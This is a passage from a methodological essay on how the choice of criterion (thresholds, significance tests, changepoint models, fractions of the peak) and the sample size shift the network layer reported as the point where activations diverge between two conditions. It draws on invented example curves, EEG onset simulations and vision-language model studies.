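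Neither method suits layers, because resampling individual layers destroys their order and the correlation between neighbours. In the series 1, 1, 2, 6, 7, 7, every possible resample splits after the third layer, so the interval has zero width even if very few photographs produced the six numbers. The two-factor bootstrap is a better choice. It resamples photographs and wordings, and the detector then runs on each resampled curve with the same penalty.

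This interval includes sampling uncertainty but not the error from choosing the wrong model. With enough photographs and wordings, a step model fitted to the nine-layer ramp would return layer 6 in every resample. Running the bootstrap with both the step and the broken-line model would reveal this error.

### What researchers do across layers

Published studies that run a changepoint algorithm over a network's layers are hard to find. Two recent papers use such algorithms on language models, but to find changes during training. *The Ignition Index* (2026) fits S-shaped curves to probe accuracy across layers, but applies PELT only to its index over 19 training checkpoints. PELT detected a change at step 256 in Pythia-410M and none in Pythia-1.4B.

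Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, looked for the point in training at which a model starts to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. They used two methods, which often disagreed widely. For one type of sentence, the first method placed the change at step 30,000 of 30,800 and the second at step 8,200. A likely reason is that the first method picks the split with the largest difference between the mean before and the mean after, without the factor $k(L-k)/L$. A mean over one or two points is very noisy, so the method favours splits near the ends. In the Chinese–English curve, it would separate only the last layer, where the difference is 0.41, instead of the last two.

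Studies that do look across layers mostly use rules that always find a change, even if there isn't one. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the layers with the largest shifts in CKA relative to their neighbours "change-point layers", and some layers will always have the largest shifts. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) assumes two breakpoints and places one in each half of the network.

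The clearest example is the percentile rule that Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) used in *When Shallow Wins*, a study of how Qwen2.5-Math-7B solves mathematics problems with and without writing out its reasoning. They measured the average length of the activation vectors at each layer and calculated how much it changed from one layer to the next. They called a layer a "reasoning transition" if its change was at or above the 75th percentile of all the changes in the network.

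This rule marks about a quarter of the layers in any network, including one with random weights. The model has 28 layers, so there are 27 changes between layers, and seven of them always lie above the 75th percentile, barring ties. Sahoo and colleagues found exactly 7.00 transitions in both modes and took this as one sign that the model's internal processing is similar in both, but the rule would have given the same number for any two conditions.

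All seven marked layers were between 20 and 28, near the output, where activation vectors tend to grow fastest, so their positions may not be informative. When Sahoo and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time, accuracy fell most for layers in the middle of the network, around 6 to 9.

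## How far does the reported layer move when the criterion changes?

Two reasonable criteria can place the divergence several layers apart, even when applied to the same activations. In one study of vision-language models, for example, researchers located the same transition both by eye and with an automatic rule.

### The visual integration point

In *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, Long, Oh and colleagues (2025) looked for the layer at which a model starts to use the image to answer a question. They ran each question with and without its image and, at every layer, measured the cosine distance between the last token's activations in the two runs.

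Removing the image changes the activations even if the answer doesn't depend on it, so the distance needs a baseline. Long and colleagues split the questions into two groups. In the vision-dependent group, removing the image changed the model's answer. In the vision-independent group, the answer stayed the same. If $D_l^{\text{dep}}$ and $D_l^{\text{ind}}$ are the average distances in the two groups at layer $l$, the visual integration point is a layer $l^*$ with

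$$D_l^{\text{dep}} - D_l^{\text{ind}} > \tau \ \text{ for all } l \ge l^*, \qquad D_l^{\text{dep}} - D_l^{\text{ind}} \approx 0 \ \text{ for all } l < l^*$$

The vision-independent questions play the same role as rewordings in a comparison of two instructions. But the definition doesn't fix the threshold $\tau$ or how close to zero is close enough. Long and colleagues chose both $\tau$ and the layer by hand for each model after looking at the curves.

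The way Long and colleagues split the questions also makes some late divergence very likely. Activations near the output determine the answer, so distances there should be larger for questions whose answer changed. As a check, they paired commonsense questions with random photographs, which made the image irrelevant by design. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, distances in the layers before the integration point were then larger for the questions that didn't need the image. The definition requires the difference in those layers to be close to zero, and in this check it was not.

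For cases where choosing by hand is impractical, they also propose an automatic rule. Let $t_l$ be the difference between the two groups at layer $l$, divided by its standard error. The rule picks the first layer where

$$t_l \ge \frac{2}{l-1} \sum_{k<l} t_k$$

so the standardized difference has to be at least twice its average over all earlier layers. They applied the rule to two sets of questions, MMBench and ViLP:

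| Model | By hand | Rule, MMBench | Rule, ViLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| InternVL3-8B | 16 | 17 | 20 |

The rule moved the reported layer earlier by four layers in one model and later by up to four in the other. Long and colleagues describe the integration point as a property of the model that hardly depends on the dataset, and their hand-picked layers fit that description. The rule's layers for InternVL3-8B fit it less well, because they differ by three between the two datasets.

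Long and colleagues compared the two methods by averaging each question's distances over the layers from the integration point to the last, then correlating this average with whether the model answered correctly. For Gemma-3-4B, the rank correlation was 0.7970 with layer 20 and 0.7973 with layer 16. For InternVL3-8B, it was 0.571 with layer 16, 0.575 with layer 17 and 0.595 with layer 20. They take this as evidence that the measure is robust, which seems right, but we can't use a correlation that barely changes to decide which layer is correct. If Gemma-3-4B has 34 layers, the average from layer 16 covers 19 layers, and 15 of them are also in the average from layer 20. The four extra layers come before the steep rise in the curve, so they add little.

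The layers before the hand-picked point are sometimes informative too. When Long and colleagues averaged the distances over those layers instead, the correlation with correct answers was only 0.15 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but 0.47 in Gemma-3-4B.

The automatic rule does not control its error rate. Suppose the two groups of questions don't differ at any layer, so that each $t_l$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. At layer 2 the rule only requires $t_2 \ge 2t_1$. The difference $t_2 - 2t_1$ is symmetric around zero, however strongly the two layers are correlated, so the rule stops at layer 2 half the time. It works better when the early layers already show a small positive difference, because later layers must then exceed a positive threshold.

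The choice of layer also affects broader conclusions. Long and colleagues report that the integration point lies at about 60% of the network's depth in Gemma-3 models of three sizes. They picked layers 20 of 34 (59%), 26 of 48 (54%) and 35 of 62 (56%) by hand. Under the rule, the smallest model's point is at layer 16, or 47% of its depth. The paper also gives two layer counts for this model, 34 and 30, and with 30 layers the hand-picked point would be at 67%.

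Palacios and colleagues looked for the same transition by intervening in the network. They let the image features skip the first layers of several models and measured performance on six vision-language tasks. Performance stayed above 90% of normal when the features skipped six layers, and fell to chance only when they skipped about half of the network. Blocking the flow of information from image tokens to text tokens also pointed to the intermediate layers. Intervening identifies a range of layers that the answer depends on instead of a single layer.

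### A simulation with a known onset

The most useful simulation of how far each criterion misses a known onset concerns brain recordings. Rousselet simulated 50 trials of pure noise and 50 trials of noise plus a signal, with 251 time points over 500 milliseconds. The signal started at 160 milliseconds, peaked at 250 and was back to zero by 342. He repeated this 10,000 times and estimated the onset with six methods:

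| Method | Bias (ms) | Mean absolute error (ms) | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint detection | 24 | 24.8 | 5.6% |
| Cluster-sum test | 34 | 34.0 | 0.3% |
| Cluster-depth test | 40 | 41.5 | 3.0% |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 40 | 42.5 | 5.4% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 | 45.8 | 1.5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 22 | 48.6 | 32.3% |

The bias is the median estimate minus the true onset, and "too early" is the share of estimates before 160 milliseconds. Every method typically detected the signal late. The maximum statistic typically detected it at 204 milliseconds, when the signal had reached about 64% of its peak. The signal had typically reached about 50% of its peak when the cluster-sum test detected it, and about 35% when changepoint detection did.

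The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure had the smallest bias but the largest average error. Many of its estimates were far too early, and they partly offset the late ones in the median. The cluster-sum test did better than expected given its weak error control. Its estimates were late, but they varied less than any other method's and almost never came before the true onset.

Rousselet also varied the number of trials from 20 to 150. More trials generally made the estimates less late and less variable, although the two false discovery rate procedures didn't improve in every respect. With 150 trials, the cluster-sum test still had a bias of 18 milliseconds.

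Combining many biased estimates doesn't remove the bias. When Rousselet simulated 20 people with slightly different onsets and took the median of their estimated onsets, the variance of the cluster-sum estimate fell from 166 to 14 square milliseconds, but its bias was still 34 milliseconds. For a network, the median divergence layer over many batches of images would also be late, because each batch gives a late estimate.

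Biases measured in milliseconds don't carry over to layers, because a layer isn't a fixed amount of time or a fixed share of the signal's rise. A bias of 24 milliseconds is 12 time points, which would be more than a third of a 32-layer network if each time point counted as one layer. The same bias is 5% of the recording, and 5% of the network would be fewer than two layers.

The ranking of the methods may not carry over either. The maximum statistic had to correct for 251 tests, but it would need a much smaller correction for 32 layers. Changepoint detection benefited from being set to find exactly two changes, but a gap between two instructions may rise and stay high. Rousselet also discarded any initial run of significant points that included time zero, because a brain can't respond to a picture at the moment it appears. In a network, such a run could contain the layer where the conditions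 first diverge.

The reason the reported layer is late does carry over, since it depends only on a signal that starts small and has to cross a threshold.

### One invented curve, many layers

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much the reported layer can vary between criteria applied to the same curve. A 12-layer network receives the same images under two instructions, each worded in several ways. Distances are cosine, in thousandths.

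| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within conditions | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 30 | 32 | 35 | 40 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 80 | 85 |
| Between conditions | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 30 | 41 | 58 | 80 | 102 | 115 | 125 |

The gap first rises above zero at layer 3. Its standard deviation across images is 10 at every layer, so with $n$ images its standard error is $10/\sqrt{n}$. To separate the effect of the criterion from the effect of chance, suppose that the observed averages equal the true ones. The criteria then report these layers:

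| Criterion | 25 images | 100 images | 2,500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity below 0.99 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Similarity below 0.95 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Similarity below 0.90 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Between-condition distance over twice the within-condition distance | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| One-sided test at 0.05, uncorrected | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| One-sided test, Bonferroni correction | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Lower 95% bound above a margin of 10 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
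| Changepoint, step model | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Changepoint, broken line | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Half of the peak gap | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 90% of the peak gap | 11 | 11 | 11 |

The reported layer ranges from layer 2 to layer 11 depending on the criterion, so a paper could describe the same network as separating the two tasks near its input or near its output.

Only the 0.99 cutoff gives a plainly wrong answer. It picks layer 2, where the distance between conditions is 12, but rewording alone also produces a distance of 12, so the cutoff is reacting to the wording. The three cutoffs give answers spread over eight layers, although 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 are all round numbers that someone might choose.

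The test against a margin of 10 gives layer 7 at all three sample sizes. The gap has to exceed $10 + 1.645 \times 2 = 13.3$ with 25 images and 10.3 with 2,500, and it jumps from 8 at layer 6 to 16 at layer 7, passing both thresholds. Changing the margin does change the layer. A margin of 20 gives layer 8, and a margin of 40 gives layer 9. A margin of 5 gives layer 6 with 100 or 2,500 images, but layer 7 with 25.

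The two changepoint models are three layers apart because the curve rises gradually, and a step model places the start of a gradual rise too late. The broken line bends at 5.7, so layer 6 is the first layer after the bend. It fits far better than the step (squared error of 153 versus 1,495). Layer 6 is still three layers after the gap first appears, because the small gaps at layers 3 to 5 barely affect the fit.

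Brain researchers often define the onset of a response as the moment it reaches a set percentage of its peak, such as 30%, as Liesefeld (2018) explains in *Estimating the Timing of Cognitive Operations With MEG/EEG Latency Measures*. In the invented curve, a 30% threshold would give layer 8. Liesefeld also describes a measure that resists noise better, the point by which half of the area under the curve has accumulated. Here the gaps add up to 346, and the running total passes half of that, 173, at layer 10.

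All such rules depend on what happens after the divergence. Suppose the gap at the last layer were 170 instead of 85 and the other 11 layers stayed the same. Half of the peak would then be 85, and the layer reported by the half-peak rule would move from 9 to 12. The layer chosen by the step model would move from 9 to 10. A change at the last layer alone would therefore make the divergence appear to start later.

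In a real study, the reported layer also varies by chance. If errors at different layers are independent, the uncorrected test with 100 images reports layer 4 in 43% of samples, layer 5 in 24%, layer 3 in 23%, and layer 1 or 2 in 10%. A bootstrap would show this spread of about five layers, but not the ten-layer spread across criteria in the table.

### Why more images give an earlier layer

The uncorrected test moves from layer 5 to layer 3 as the number of images grows, although the network and the true gaps stay the same. To see why, suppose the gap is zero up to layer $l_0$ and then rises by $a$ at each layer:

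$$G_l = a\,(l - l_0) \quad \text{for } l > l_0$$

If the standard deviation across images is $\sigma$, the gap has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The test finds a difference when the gap exceeds $z$ standard errors, where $z$ is 1.645 for a single one-sided test at the 0.05 level and larger after a correction for multiple tests. Setting $a(l - l_0)$ equal to $z\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ gives the point of detection:

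$$l_{\text{detect}} \approx l_0 + \frac{z\,\sigma}{a\sqrt{n}}$$

The reported layer is the first whole number above this value. The delay is always positive, and quadrupling the number of images halves it.

Rousselet's simulation gives a rough check of the formula. The cluster-sum test was 34 milliseconds late with 50 trials. With 150 trials the formula predicts a delay of $34/\sqrt{3}$, or about 20 milliseconds, and he found 18.

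FieldTrip's *How can I determine the onset of an effect?* makes the same argument for brain recordings, where the t-value grows with the square root of the number of trials.

How quickly the delay shrinks depends on how the gap begins. If the gap starts more gently, as $a(l - l_0)^2$, the delay is the square root of $z\sigma/(a\sqrt{n})$, and halving it takes 16 times as many images. In the invented curve, the gap doubles at each layer from 3 to 7, so using four times as many images, which halves the threshold, moves detection one layer earlier. This happens between 25 and 100 images, with and without the Bonferroni correction.

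With enough images, an ordinary significance test places the divergence at the first layer where the difference between the conditions isn't exactly zero, which is often the first attention layer.

The drift stops earlier if the analysis treats wordings as a sample too. If having only a few wordings adds a standard error of $\omega$, which more images can't reduce, the formula becomes

$$l_{\text{detect}} \approx l_0 + \frac{z}{a}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \omega^2}$$

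With $\omega = 1$ in the invented example, the uncorrected test gives layers 5, 5 and 4 instead of 5, 4 and 3. Even with unlimited images, it would give layer 4, and reaching an earlier layer would require more wordings.

For an effect that is already established, FieldTrip suggests fitting a line to the rising part of the curve and finding where the line crosses zero. In the invented curve, a line through layers 7 to 10 crosses zero at layer 6.2, regardless of the number of images. Using layers 6 to 9 gives 5.6 and using layers 8 to 11 gives 6.1, so the choice of layers matters only a little here. Like the broken line, this method finds where the main rise begins and ignores the small gaps before it.

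### A weaker effect looks like a later one

The formula also shows how much later a weaker effect crosses a threshold, since the slope $a$ is in the denominator.

Suppose two 32-layer models both start to separate two instructions just after layer 10, with $\sigma = 10$. In the strong model the gap grows by 2 per layer, and in the weak model it grows by 0.5. With a Bonferroni correction, $z$ is 2.955, and the tests give these layers:

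| Images | Strong model | Weak model | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13 | 22 | 9 |
| 100 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| 400 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 2,500 | 11 | 12 | 1 |

The two onsets are identical, but a researcher with 25 images per model might conclude that the weak model processes the instruction nine layers later. Greater variation between images has the same effect as a smaller slope, because only the ratio $\sigma/a$ matters. Activations will therefore seem to diverge late on a task whose effect varies a lot between images.

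To give both models the same delay, the weak model would need $(2/0.5)^2 = 16$ times as many images. With 1,600 images for the weak model and 100 for the strong one, both tests give layer 12. This is hard to arrange in practice because it requires knowing the slopes near the onset, where the curve is least certain.

Halving every gap in the 12-layer example, with the same within-condition distances and 100 images, shows which criteria are affected:

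| Criterion | Original gaps | Halved gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity below 0.99 | 2 | 2 |
| Similarity below 0.95 | 8 | 9 |
| Similarity below 0.90 | 10 | None |
| Between-condition distance over twice the within-condition distance | 8 | 10 |
| One-sided test, uncorrected | 4 | 5 |
| One-sided test, Bonferroni correction | 5 | 6 |
| Lower 95% bound above a margin of 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Changepoint, step model | 9 | 9 |
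| Changepoint, broken line | 6 | 6 |
| Half of the peak gap | 9 | 9 |
| 90% of the peak gap | 11 | 11 |

When the effect is weaker, every rule with a fixed threshold reports a later layer or none, except the 0.99 cutoff, which was triggered by the wording. The changepoint models and the fractions of the peak depend only on the curve's shape, so the layers they report stay the same, but they become less precise because the same noise is larger relative to the curve. They also require the two curves to have the same shape. If one model's gap keeps growing up to the output and the other's levels off, the first model will reach half of its peak later, even if both gaps start at the same layer.

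The layer reported by the minimum-effect test shifts for a different reason than in the ordinary tests. When the gaps are halved, the true gap reaches the margin of 10 one layer later, at layer 8, however many images are used. This doesn't mean that the weaker effect starts later.

A bias matters less when both sides of a comparison share it. Rousselet simulated two groups of 20 people whose average onsets differed by 10 milliseconds and estimated each onset with changepoint detection. The individual estimates were late, but the estimated difference between the groups was unbiased because the signal was equally strong in both. He warns that the difference may be biased if the groups differ in response shape or signal-to-noise ratio. Two models, or two tasks in one model, will often differ in both respects.

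Rahimimovassagh and colleagues simulated pairs of signals with the same onset but different strengths to estimate how much delay a difference in strength alone would cause. A measured delay supports a claim about timing only if it is longer than the simulated one. The simulated delay depends on the assumed noise and on how fast the signal rises, so it can serve as a benchmark, but subtracting it from the measured delay would not give the true difference in onset.

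Long and colleagues put the visual integration point at layer 15 of 24 in SmolVLM (63% of the way through) and at layer 12 of 40 in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision (30%). They note that the two groups of questions separate less clearly in SmolVLM. Its point may be later because the model uses the image later, or because the difference is weaker and becomes visible to the eye only in deeper layers.

Their results for LLaVA-v1.5 are easier to interpret. As this model was trained to follow instructions about images, the average distance after the integration point grew steadily, while the point itself stayed at around layer 12. A growing effect should cross a fixed threshold at earlier layers, so a study with one cutoff for all training stages could have reported that the model was learning to use the image at earlier layers. But choosing the point by eye is also uncertain, as Long and colleagues used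 layer 9 in their main analysis of the fully trained model.
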